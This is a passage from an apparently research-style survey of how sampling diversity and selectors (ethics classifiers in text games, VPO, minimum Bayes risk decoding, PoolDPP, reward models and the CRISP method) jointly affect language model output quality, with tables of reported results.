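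Both problems occur in MACHIAVELLI. Mujtaba and colleagues report that some scenes require a violation to make progress and that in others every option is a violation. Their classifiers catch most violations, with an average recall of 89.6%, but they also raise many false alarms, so the average F1 score, which combines recall with precision, is only 24.4%. Based on the reported figures, about one in nine actions flagged for killing involves a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they make the agents act more conservatively. That is reasonable for safety, but each false alarm can still divert the agent from a harmless action that earns points.

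Neither a conflict between points and ethics nor classifier mistakes seem to explain most of the loss. If the conflict were strong, steering towards violations should lose far fewer points than steering away from them, but the two directions differ by only 0.1 points at α = 0.2 and 1.4 at α = 0.8. Classifier mistakes could lower scores in both directions, but the oracle makes none relative to the labels and still scores only 13.1 points, 1.2 more than the classifier at α = 1. Both the oracle and the classifiers ignore points, even in scenes where nothing ethical is at stake. The most likely explanation is that most of the lost points come from replacing a competent player's choices with nearly arbitrary ones.

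The violation scores support this reading. Steering *towards* violations at α = 0.2 lowered the total from 162 to 108. Each of the ten kinds of violation that Mujtaba and colleagues studied fell below the unsteered agent's level in the runs meant to increase it. Much of the headline improvement therefore comes from the agent playing more like the random one, which scores 100 on violations. The classifiers do affect the behaviour they target. At α = 0.8 the deception score was 71 when steering away from deception and 159 when steering towards it, against 142 for the unsteered agent. The total moves less, partly because avoiding one violation can mean committing another. In many scenes, for example, deception is the milder alternative to killing.

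The artificial conscience gives a rough limit on how much of the score loss is unavoidable in these games. It has almost the same violation total as the shaped agent at α = 0.2 (105.7 against 106.0) but scores 27.65 points against 19.2. An agent can therefore reach that total while losing no more than about 2 of the 10.5 points. The comparison is imperfect because the conscience agent could learn new routes during training and commits a different mix of violations. It also doesn't establish how many points an agent would lose at a much lower violation total.

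### Separating selector error from conflict

To separate conflict from selector error, an experiment would replace the classifier's predictions with the true labels and keep the agent and selection rule the same. The rule must also use the agent's preferences, unlike the oracle in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. One suitable rule is a veto, under which the agent takes its highest-rated action among those without a violation label and chooses freely if every action has one. The points it loses with true labels measure the conflict for that agent, and the additional loss with the classifier's labels measures selector error. Running the mixing formula with a uniform random chooser in place of the classifier would show how many points the agent loses from dilution alone.

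*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) made the central comparison on 25 older text adventures. Its filter subtracts 10 from the Q-value of any action judged immoral, which in practice bans the action. The researchers ran the filter with a learned classifier and with true labels. They also tried a version without a threshold, which subtracts 10 times the classifier's raw probability.

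| Filter | Immorality | Percentage of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Classifier with threshold | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| True labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Classifier without threshold | 2.42 | 3.08 |

Using true labels removed 96% of the immorality and lowered completion by only 0.16 points. That drop is small compared with the variation between games. With true labels, completion fell from 5.32 to 2.57 in *Zork I* and rose from 12.19 to 15.47 in *Zork III*. The last row shows the effect of the selection rule. The same kind of classifier lowered completion by 0.60 points without a threshold and by 0.04 with one, because without the threshold, small errors in its scores affected choices that had nothing to do with morality.

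This is weaker evidence than it appears that reward and ethics are compatible. The agents completed less than 4% of the games, so they may have got stuck before reaching the difficult choices. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs that earn full scores were immoral. The filter also ran during training, as the artificial conscience does, so the agents could learn to work around it. A language model, GPT-2, proposed the actions, so the options were not fixed as they are in MACHIAVELLI.

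Other results suggest that avoiding harm need not reduce task performance much. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, restricted an agent on the same 25 games to actions that a language model judged socially acceptable. The agent improved on the best previous task performance by 4% and behaved harmfully 25% less often than strong earlier alignment methods. In June 2026 results on Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* page, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 134% of a random agent's achievement score on the benchmark's 30 test games, with 92% of its violations. Moderate success is evidently possible without extra violations. However, the points-trained agent earned about 210% of the random agent's achievements on its ten games, and conflicts between achievement and avoiding harm may be more common at that level.

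### How fixed the options are

The list of actions is fixed within a scene, but not over a whole game. The benchmark uses games from the publisher Choice of Games. *By the Numbers* (Fabulich, 2011) calls the publisher's design method delayed branching, in which early choices change numerical scores that decide how later choices turn out. In *Choice of the Dragon*, a player who favoured brutality in the first chapter wins a fair duel later, while one who favoured finesse loses the duel but can set a successful trap. Early choices can also change the list of actions, because the publisher's scripting language lets an author hide an option or grey it out depending on variables set earlier (forum thread, *If and selectable_if?*).

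A shaped agent that spares someone in an early scene may therefore face different options, or worse outcomes from the same ones, for the rest of the game. Loops in the story also lengthen some playthroughs, which changes the points an agent can collect. The final scores still measure the total effect of changing the selector, as they do when a selector picks chunks of a partly written answer, but not how well the two selectors choose from identical lists.

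Because the games are deterministic, an experimenter could directly measure how many points the agent loses when shaping changes a choice. The experimenter would save the game at each scene on the unsteered agent's path and record what the shaped agent would pick there. Wherever the two differ, the experimenter would take the shaped agent's action once and let the unsteered agent finish the game. The change in final points is the effect of that one choice, and the labels show whether it avoided a real violation or followed a false alarm. This test would probably overstate some losses, because the unsteered agent may play badly in branches it rarely visited during training.

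## Diverse candidates and competent candidates

In a text game, the author decides how many good options a scene offers. When a model samples its own candidates, that number depends on the model's training and the generation settings. A pool of 30 answers can hold 30 copies of one good answer or 30 different bad ones, and in either case choosing among them helps little. Variety helps only if at least one candidate is better than the model's usual answer.

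### Training a model to write a varied pool

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a model by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write answers that score well. The baseline, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples eight answers to each prompt, gives each a single score and raises the probability of those that beat the group's average. Over many prompts, this concentrates probability on the kind of answer that scores best, so samples become nearly identical.

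Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) changes two things. The model writes three answers one after another in a single output, so each answer can take account of the earlier ones. The reward also keeps its components separate, as a list r(y) for each answer y. The training algorithm draws random weightings w of the components, takes the best of the three answers under each weighting, and averages the results:

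R(S) = E_w [ max_{y ∈ S} w · r(y) ]

Here S is the set of three answers, and the weights in w are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are two components, with answer A scoring (1, 0) and answer B scoring (0, 1). Three copies of A earn 0.5 on average, the mean of the first weight. A set containing both A and B always earns the larger of the two weights, which averages 0.75. Adding an answer that scores (0.49, 0.49) to that set would gain nothing, since A or B beats it under every weighting. VPO therefore favours answers that score highly on one component and can miss an answer that does fairly well on both.

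### What the pools contained

The clearest comparison uses MuSiQue, a test whose questions require combining two to four facts from 20 paragraphs. Citing the right paragraphs counts for four sevenths of the score, and the wording of the final answer counts for three sevenths. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each method and sampled 30 answers to each of 300 held-out questions at temperature 0.7. For VPO, the 30 answers came from ten sets of three.

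Two candidates count as distinct if their reward components differ, and a candidate counts as competent if it earns at least half the maximum score. Best@30 is the score of the best candidate in the pool, averaged over questions, so it equals the average score an oracle selector would achieve.

| | Base model | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidates per pool | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Competent distinct candidates per pool | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
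| Best@30 | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.832 |

The base model had the most varied pools but the lowest best@30, because many of its candidates scored zero on every component. GRPO improved the answers but left little more than one kind of answer per pool. VPO kept most of the base model's variety and nearly tripled the number of competent distinct candidates. However, the threshold for competence is lenient. An answer that cites every right paragraph but gets the question wrong scores four sevenths and counts as competent.

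VPO's typical candidate was also worse than GRPO's. In separate training runs on MuSiQue, a single draw averaged 0.663 for VPO and 0.735 for GRPO, while best@30 was 0.847 for VPO and 0.767 for GRPO. Relative to a single GRPO answer, VPO has a generation cost of 0.072 and, under oracle selection, a selection cost of −0.184.

A real selector recovers only a share of the oracle's gain over a random pick. If that share is s for both pools, the selected answers score 0.663 + 0.184s with VPO and 0.735 + 0.032s with GRPO. These scores are equal at s = 0.47, so a selector that recovers less than about half of the available gain would return better answers from GRPO's less varied pool.

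Each score comes from a single training run, and GRPO's best@30 differed by 0.039 between its two runs. VPO led by more than that in both pairs of runs, by 0.104 in one and 0.080 in the other. Some of its advantage at small pool sizes may come from extra feedback, because VPO scores three answers per output during training. When GRPO received as many scored answers, VPO's lead at best@3 shrank from 0.038 to 0.016.

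### Temperature as a substitute

Raising the temperature also makes a model's answers more diverse, and it needs no retraining. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether it would let GRPO match VPO on MuSiQue and on EUREQA, where the model must identify five hidden names linked in a chain. The table shows the best@30 scores.

| Temperature | GRPO on MuSiQue | VPO on MuSiQue | GRPO on EUREQA | VPO on EUREQA |
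|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| 1.0 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| 1.2 | 0.781 | 0.859 | 0.270 | 0.289 |
| 1.5 | 0.788 | 0.865 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

On MuSiQue, a higher temperature improved both methods by about 0.02, so the gap between them hardly changed. Single-draw scores stayed flat, so the extra randomness did little harm but also added few better answers. This is probably because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one approach mostly rewords that approach when its tokens are sampled more randomly.

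The result on EUREQA is less clear. Raising the temperature closed more than half of the gap there, and the remaining 0.014 is smaller than the standard deviation of VPO's score. GRPO was still improving at a temperature of 1.5 on both tests, so higher temperatures might improve it further.

### Where the base model or GRPO did better

A model that produces mostly poor candidates can still outperform a more competent one if the pool is large and the selector is perfect. In another test, Qwen3-4B had to find routes through small mazes, collecting gold and diamonds and avoiding lava. With three candidates, the untrained model's best route scored 0.341 on average, against 0.512 for the VPO-trained model. With ten candidates they were level, and with 30 the untrained model scored 0.714 against 0.593. Its rare good routes were better than most of the trained model's routes, and an oracle selects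 the best route however many failures the pool contains. Higher temperatures produced the same kind of crossover on hard mathematics problems.

Variety can also fail to help at any pool size. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, the reward components were five ratings from one reward model, including helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 across VPO's answers, so there were few trade-offs for different answers to cover. VPO scored 0.700 with a single draw, against 0.741 for GRPO, and only roughly matched GRPO with about 50 candidates, at 0.776 against 0.779. Of all these tests, this one most resembles ordinary steering with a preference-trained reward model.

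### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The selectors so far score each candidate on its own. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a method from speech recognition and machine translation, instead returns the candidate most similar to a set of other samples:

ŷ = argmax_{h ∈ H} (1/|R|) Σ_{r ∈ R} u(h, r)

H is the candidate pool, and R is a set of pseudo-references, translations that the model samples to stand in for human ones. The utility u(h, r) is an automatic measure of how good h would be if r were a correct translation. If u is 1 when two final answers agree and 0 otherwise, and the same samples serve as candidates and pseudo-references, the formula becomes a majority vote. The method works to the extent that the model's samples cluster around good translations.

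Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, kept this rule fixed and varied the sampler. For each sentence they drew 1,024 translations and made about a million pairwise comparisons using BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. One sampler was epsilon sampling, which removes every token whose original probability is below a threshold, here 0.02, so at most 50 tokens can remain at each step. Top-p has no such limit, and in one of their examples it kept almost 400 tokens to cover 90% of the probability. A high temperature then makes the unlikely tokens among them much more probable. At temperature 2, English–German translations scored 79.6 on BLEURT with epsilon sampling, about 70 with top-p and about 45 with no truncation.

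Professional translators then marked the errors in the selected translations, scoring most major errors 5 points and most minor ones 1. The next table compares epsilon sampling at two temperatures with beam search, which builds a translation from the most probable partial translations.

| Language pair | BLEURT, T = 1 | BLEURT, T = 2 | Errors, T = 1 | Errors, T = 2 | Errors, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
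| English–German | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| English–Chinese | 67.2 | 68.9 | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| German–English | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Chinese–English | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.02 | 3.38 | 3.61 |

Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 had the fewest errors of any sampler in all four language pairs. Doubling the temperature raised BLEURT in three pairs but increased the error score from human raters in all four, by 12% to 22%, so a developer who looked only at BLEURT would have chosen the worse setting.

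This experiment cannot show whether the loss came from candidate generation or selection, because the same 1,024 samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references. Changing the sampler therefore changed both the candidates and the standard MBR used to score them, even though the selection rule stayed the same.

### Candidates and pseudo-references separated

A year later, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) varied the samplers for candidates and pseudo-references separately in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*. They translated 1,000 sentences between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions, with 100 samples of each kind. They first measured the oracle score of each sampler's candidates, then fixed the candidates to epsilon sampling and varied only the pseudo-references. They used COMET22, another neural network that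 predicts human ratings, for both the utility and the final grade. The scores below are averages over the four directions.

| Sampler | Oracle score when used for candidates | MBR score when used for pseudo-references |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 85.10 | 85.94 |
| Beam search | 87.85 | 85.61 |
| Epsilon, 0.02 | 88.13 | 86.03 |
| Top-p, 0.6 | 87.71 | 85.82 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 87.65 | 86.16 |

The right-hand column isolates selection because every row uses the same candidate sampler. Changing only the pseudo-references moved the result by up to 0.55 points. In every translation direction, epsilon sampling gave the best candidates and top-p at 0.9 gave the best pseudo-references. Beam search produced good candidates but the worst pseudo-references. Sampling without truncation produced by far the weakest candidates but nearly the best pseudo-references. A bad translation takes up a place in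 the candidate pool, but as one of 100 pseudo-references it has little effect on the average.

Even with the best pseudo-references, MBR scored about 2 points below the oracle on the epsilon candidates. The true gap could be larger, because COMET22 was used both to choose the outputs and to score them.

Ohashi and colleagues compared six sampler settings and found that MBR performed better when human translations looked less like outliers among the pseudo-references. This measure predicted performance better than how much of the model's total probability the distinct samples covered, which Freitag and colleagues had suggested was the reason epsilon sampling worked well. Coverage correlated negatively with performance. Six settings are few, but the result suggests that pseudo-references help when they resemble human translations, and that variety alone is not enough.

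### Bias and diversity in the selector's estimates

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, gave a formula for the role of variety among pseudo-references. Let û_i be the human rating of candidate i, u_ij its utility against pseudo-reference j, and ū_i the average of these utilities, which MBR uses as its estimate of quality. Averaging over candidates and pseudo-references,

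mean (û_i − ū_i)² = mean (û_i − u_ij)² − mean (ū_i − u_ij)²

The left side is the error of MBR's estimates. Kamigaito and colleagues call the first term on the right bias and the second diversity. Suppose humans rate a translation 0.8, and it scores 0.5 and 0.9 against two pseudo-references. The average score is 0.7, so the squared error is 0.01. The bias is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05 and the diversity is 0.04, so bias minus diversity is also 0.01.

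If both pseudo-references had given 0.7, the bias would have been 0.01, the diversity would have been zero, and the error would have been the same. More disagreement therefore helps only if it increases diversity by more than it increases the bias of the individual estimates. Because the error cannot be negative, diversity cannot exceed bias, so when the individual estimates are accurate, diversity can reduce the error only slightly.

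Kamigaito and colleagues tested this on six datasets for translation, summarisation and image captioning, with 64 candidates from epsilon sampling and five samplers for the pseudo-references. Sampling without truncation had the highest bias on five of the six datasets, but its diversity sometimes made it the best choice. With 64 pseudo-references, averaging the utilities of eight networks trained from different random seeds improved scores on every dataset, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

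The formula measures disagreement among the estimates for one candidate, and Kamigaito and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain the benefit of having different candidates. It also measures the error of the estimates rather than the quality of the choice. Adding 0.2 to every candidate's estimate would change the error, but MBR would still return the same translation.

According to *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026), most recent research on MBR has tried to make it faster or improve its output. The gains may be smaller with current models. In *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026), MBR with 32 samples from Qwen models performed about as well as greedy decoding and used much more compute, though it reduced hallucinations and empty outputs. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk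 Decoding* (2026) proposes a remedy for overfitting to the utility, which remains a research problem.

### Variety from planning

A developer can also ask the model for different approaches before it writes any answer. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) did this with a method called GROOT. The model first draws up a tree of the decisions a problem involves, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure. It picks several distinct paths through the tree and turns each into a short plan. Each plan then goes into a separate prompt, and the model writes a full solution from it.

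Of 1,833 programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts, GROOT solved 155 at least once with four samples per problem. Independent sampling solved 42, or 60 at temperature 1.5. Planning also helped in a task without a right answer, where the model had to plan roughly the next 200 words of a story. A plan scored higher the easier it made the real continuation to predict. With 16 samples each, GROOT found high-quality plans for 286 story sections, and independent sampling found them for 156.

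Gurung and colleagues estimate that independent sampling at temperature 1.5 would need about 26 samples to match GROOT's four on the programming problems. This estimate is too high, because they scaled down in proportion from the 379 problems that independent sampling solved with 64 samples, and coverage rises fastest over the first few draws. Drawing a straight line between the measured results at 4 and 64 samples gives 22, which is still an upper estimate for the same reason. The comparison also leaves out the extra planning call that GROOT needs for each problem. The choice of problems favours GROOT too, since ordinary sampling had already failed on nearly all of them.

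Other changes to the prompt can make answers more diverse at a moderate temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the language in which a model reasons. Mixing languages at temperature 1 gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at temperature 2. As with mixed temperatures, the single-draw score of a pool drawn from several prompts can change as the developer adds more prompts.

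### Variety from choosing a subset

Another approach leaves sampling alone and picks a varied subset from a large pool. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) introduces PoolDPP, which represents each answer as a vector of length 1, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. The probability of choosing a subset is proportional to the product of its members' qualities times the squared volume that their vectors span. For two answers with qualities κ₁ and κ₂ and an angle θ between their vectors, this is

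κ₁ κ₂ (1 − cos² θ)

Two near-duplicate answers with a cosine similarity of 0.95 get a factor of 0.0975, while two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.5 get 0.75, so at equal quality the more varied pair is nearly eight times as likely. Quality is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, raised to a power that sets how much that probability counts.

The researchers used PoolDPP to choose ten solutions to each GSM8K problem from a pool generated by Gemma-2-9B. With almost all the weight on variety, the chosen solutions were much more varied by PoolDPP's own measure, but coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) was 91.5%, slightly below the 92.5% of ordinary sampling. The share of correct solutions fell much further, from 68.2% to 50.2%. An oracle would therefore lose 1 point from the change, while a random pick would lose 18. Anyone who narrows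 a pool this way should measure the single-draw score before and after, to avoid attributing a loss caused by the subset rule to the sampler.

PoolDPP did better where the task called for different answers. On Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous database questions with up to three valid readings each, it found more of the readings than ordinary sampling at comparable precision over much of the range. Its results still depended on the sampler, because PoolDPP can only select from the pools, which contained at most 42% of the valid readings.

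### Why measures of diversity disagree

Surface measures count distinct sequences of words, so they treat two paraphrases as different. That can mislead in translation, where *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) finds that current systems vary their wording while keeping the meaning, within certain temperature limits. Measures based on vectors, like PoolDPP's, are meant to capture meaning but depend on the network that produces the vectors. On GSM8K, a small network distinguished the structures of solutions less clearly than a larger one did, and neither was designed to tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

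Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured the diversity of a pool's rewards by adding up the differences between two candidates' reward components and averaging over all pairs. This measure does not count paraphrases as diverse, but it still did not predict which pool was best on MuSiQue.

| Model | Reward diversity | Best@30 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.054 | 0.728 |
| Max@k training | 0.175 | 0.802 |
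| VPO | 0.587 | 0.832 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.814 | 0.633 |
| Base model asked for three answers | 0.855 | 0.506 |

Max@k training rewards the best of several independent answers under one fixed score. It achieved about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO with less than a third of VPO's diversity. Multi-RLVR has the model write three answers at once, as VPO does, but adds up their scores under one fixed weighting. Its answers were more diverse than VPO's, but its best@30 was much lower.

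Unreadable answers can raise the diversity score because they count as zero on every component. A pool of 15 perfect and 15 unreadable answers would have a diversity of about 2.6 out of a possible 5, although it contains only two kinds of answer. The comparison between VPO and Multi-RLVR also depends on when the researchers take the samples. VPO's pools were more diverse during training on MuSiQue, when the temperature was higher and duplicates were replaced by zeros, but less diverse in the final evaluation.

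Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied several measures to the base model, GRPO and VPO on MuSiQue. Of these measures, only the number of competent distinct candidates ranked the three in the same order as best@30. Computing this number requires a grade for every candidate, and a developer who has those grades can calculate the single-draw and oracle scores directly.

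## A reward model that misjudges high-temperature candidates

Best-of-N can lose accuracy as the temperature rises, even when the pool still contains correct answers and a simple vote still selects them. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report this loss for two language models solving mathematics problems. They attribute it to an interaction between generation and selection, in which sampling at a high temperature produces more unusual wrong answers and the reward model gives some of these its highest scores.

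### Accuracy as the temperature rises

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer MATH-500 problems, with two Skywork reward models as selectors. The outcome reward model scores a finished solution as a whole, and the process reward model scores the steps of its reasoning.

For both generators, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as the temperature increased, while majority-voting accuracy and coverage stayed level until about 0.9. Li and colleagues plot these results without giving the values. Some of the curves' shape may be noise, since five repeats of best-of-N at a fixed setting, with Qwen2.5-3B and the process reward model, gave accuracies from 61% to 70% on MATH. But the decline appeared with both generators, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

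The outcome reward model did well on RewardBench, the usual test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. It scored 93.1, compared with 84.3 for an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Choosing from a pool is harder, because a correct answer must outscore every wrong one. In a preliminary comparison with ten samples per problem, Li and colleagues tried four reward models on Qwen2.5-3B's answers, and all four did worse than voting.

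They found a similar pattern in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds solutions step by step as branches of a tree and uses rewards to decide which branches to extend. Accuracy was highest with five branches at each step and fell with many more. This result is harder to interpret because the number of attempts was fixed, so a wider tree left fewer attempts for each branch.

### Rare wrong answers with high rewards

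To see which mistakes got the highest rewards, Li and colleagues took the top-scoring wrong response to each question and counted how often its final answer appeared in the whole pool. For most questions, it appeared fewer than five times. They also measured the entropy of the wrong answers, which is higher when the answers are spread over more values, and concluded that higher temperatures produce more of these rare wrong answers.

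They suggest that the reward model misjudges high-temperature candidates because of its training data, which mostly consists of pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. These pairs cover only a small part of what a language model can write, so the scores may be unreliable for unusual responses. This explanation is plausible, but the frequency counts do not test it.

The counts also lack a base rate. Suppose a pool of 128 responses contains 60 wrong ones, of which 20 share one final answer and the other 40 all differ. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to how common an answer is would still give a one-off answer the top score among the wrong responses two times out of three. To show a bias towards rare answers, Li and colleagues would have to compare the rare answers' share of the top scores with their share of all wrong responses. Rare wrong answers can hurt best-of-N even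 without such a bias, because a response needs only one high score to be selected, whereas an answer that appears once has little effect on a vote.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes one condition in which reward-model selection failed on a pool of MATH answers. The top 1% by score were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to include a final answer that a program could extract. Some of the highest-scoring mistakes may therefore be incomplete solutions rather than persuasive ones. However, these correlations don't show which feature raised the scores.

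### Easy and hard questions

Li and colleagues also sorted questions by how often the generator got them right in ten samples. Level 1 questions had at least nine correct samples, and level 5 questions had at most one. The table compares voting and best-of-N for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, with 128 samples per question.

| Level | Questions | Voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
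| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Compared with voting, the outcome reward model picked the correct answer on 10 fewer questions in the first three levels and 22 more in the last two. The process reward model picked it on 41 fewer and 25 more. On level 1, the process reward model may have done worse than a random pick, which would probably have been right more than 90% of the time. If so, its selection cost was positive on the questions that were easiest for the generator.

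Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers sorted the questions. With 128 samples, voting is almost certain to succeed when most samples are correct, so a reward model can hardly improve on it on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the correct answer is rarely the most common one, so a reward model can't do much worse than voting. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with MATH's own difficulty levels, which do not depend on the generator. On the easiest level, voting scored 93%, the outcome reward model 86% and the process reward model 79%. On the hardest level, the scores were 37%, 38% and 46%, respectively.

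The results were less uniform on other tests. On GSM8K, the process reward model beat voting at every difficulty level except the easiest and scored 87.8% overall, against 83.2% for voting. On 200 problems from OlympiadBench, a harder competition test, it matched or beat voting at every level.

A selector can have little room to improve on a majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. The majority vote was correct 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was correct 87.7% of the time. A selector could therefore gain at most 9.3 percentage points over voting, and it would lose accuracy each time it overrode a correct vote.

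### CRISP

Li and colleagues designed a method called CRISP (Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing) to address these problems. It works as follows.

1. The model writes 16 complete solutions at temperature 0.7.
2. CRISP groups the solutions by final answer. If all 16 agree, it returns one of them and stops, which avoids using the reward model on questions that are probably easy.
3. Otherwise, it normalises the rewards and adds them up within each group.
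4. It takes the highest-scoring solution from each of the best one or two groups and keeps only the opening steps, called a prefix.
5. The model writes new solutions that continue from these prefixes. CRISP adds them to the pool, groups the solutions again and repeats the process with longer prefixes, up to a set limit. It then returns a solution from the best group.

Suppose two solutions reach the same final answer with rewards of 0.6 and 0.7, and a third reaches a different answer with 0.8. Best-of-N picks the third solution, but CRISP prefers the first answer, whose total is 1.3. In general, a group's total is the number of solutions in it, f, times their average reward r̄. The correct answer (c) beats a wrong one (w) when

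f_c / f_w > r̄_w / r̄_c

A rare answer therefore needs a much higher average reward to win, whether it is wrong or correct. If the correct answer appears twice with an average reward of 0.9, its total of 1.8 loses to the total of 3 for a wrong answer that appears ten times with an average of 0.3. Adding rewards therefore reduces the reward model's advantage over voting on hard questions.

The next table shows accuracy with the process reward model. Like CRISP, the reward-weighted vote adds up the rewards of solutions with the same final answer, but it generates no new solutions. Beam search here ranks partial solutions by reward.

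| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, Olympiad | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | Llama, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78% | 46% | 24% | 85% | 38% | 11% |
| Voting | 83% | 64% | 31% | 91% | 57% | 16% |
| Best-of-32 | 87% | 61% | 34% | 95% | 62% | 23% |
| Reward-weighted vote | 86% | 60% | 36% | 94% | 62% | 24% |
| Beam search | 95% | 73% | 34% | 94% | 56% | 15% |
| CRISP | 96% | 76% | 39% | 95% | 67% | 26% |

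CRISP was less successful with the outcome reward model. On MATH with Llama, best-of-32 scored 47% and CRISP 49%, both well below the 57% for voting.

Most of CRISP's improvement seems to come from the new candidates. Over five runs with Qwen and the process reward model on MATH, best-of-N averaged 65.2%, the reward-weighted vote 68.6% and CRISP 76.8%. Adding up rewards accounts for about 3.4 points of CRISP's 11.6-point gain over best-of-N. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, also support this.

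| Version of CRISP | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73% | 78% |
| Without early stopping | 72% | 76% |
| Without grouping by answer | 71% | 75% |
| Without prefixes | 64% | 72% |

Without prefixes, the method builds solutions step by step in a tree, so the last row compares two ways of generating candidates. Grouping mattered more in an ablation in the paper's first version, which used 200 MATH problems and the outcome reward model. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.5% without grouping and to 64.0% without prefixes.

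CRISP's success is therefore weak evidence that high scores for rare wrong answers were the main problem. Prefixes make the solutions less varied, as Li and colleagues intended, but starting from promising work may also raise the share of correct ones. The reported runs also start at temperature 0.7, so they don't show whether CRISP would prevent the decline at higher temperatures.

### Separating the possible causes

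A formula from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, shows what could have changed with temperature. If each of N independent draws is correct with probability p, best-of-N returns a correct answer with probability

Σ_k C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k) A(k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N draws, so the part before A(k) is the chance that exactly k are correct. A(k) is the chance that the reward model then picks a correct one, which happens when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Wrong answers with a lower average score can still win if their scores vary more.

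A higher temperature could lower p, which would put more wrong answers in the pool. It could also lower A(k) by producing wrong answers that score higher or correct answers that score lower. Li and colleagues' explanation requires A(k) to fall, but a fall in p alone could produce the same curves.

Suppose a question has 32 samples, every correct sample gives the same final answer, and every wrong sample gives a different one. Suppose also that each wrong sample has a small, independent chance of outscoring all the correct ones.

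| | Wrong samples | Chance for each wrong sample | Random pick | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 10 | 2% | 69% | 82% |
| High temperature, more wrong samples | 16 | 2% | 50% | 72% |
| High temperature, higher-scoring wrong samples | 10 | 3.2% | 69% | 72% |

Voting is right in all three cases, and the pool always contains a correct answer. Best-of-32 loses about 10 points in both high-temperature cases, which differ only in the accuracy of a random pick. Relative to a random pick at the low temperature, the generation cost is 19 points in the second row and zero in the third. The selection cost is −22 points in the second row and about −3 in the third. In the second row, the reward model improves on a random pick by more than at the low temperature, even though final accuracy is lower.

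A similar pattern appears across difficulty levels with temperature unchanged. Voting scored 98.8% on both level 1 and level 2, but accuracy fell from 99.4% to 92.8% with the outcome reward model and from 88.3% to 71.1% with the process reward model. Level 2 questions have a lower share of correct samples by definition, but their solutions may also be harder to score, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of p. It does show that voting can stay equally accurate while the pool gets worse.

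Li and colleagues do not report the single-draw score at each temperature. They give single-answer scores only in the first row of the CRISP table, without stating the temperature. Other studies do not settle how the score would have changed with temperature. It was nearly flat for the Qwen3-4B model that Wu and colleagues tested, but on MATH-500 it was highest at 0.2 for three of the four models that Orly and colleagues tested. The data therefore cannot separate a drop in candidate quality from a change in how well the reward model selects.

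Averaging the grades used to compute coverage would give the missing score at each temperature. A further test could compare pools drawn at different temperatures that have the same numbers of correct and wrong answers to each question. If the reward model still did worse on the high-temperature pools, the cause would be the kind of answers in them rather than the number of wrong ones.

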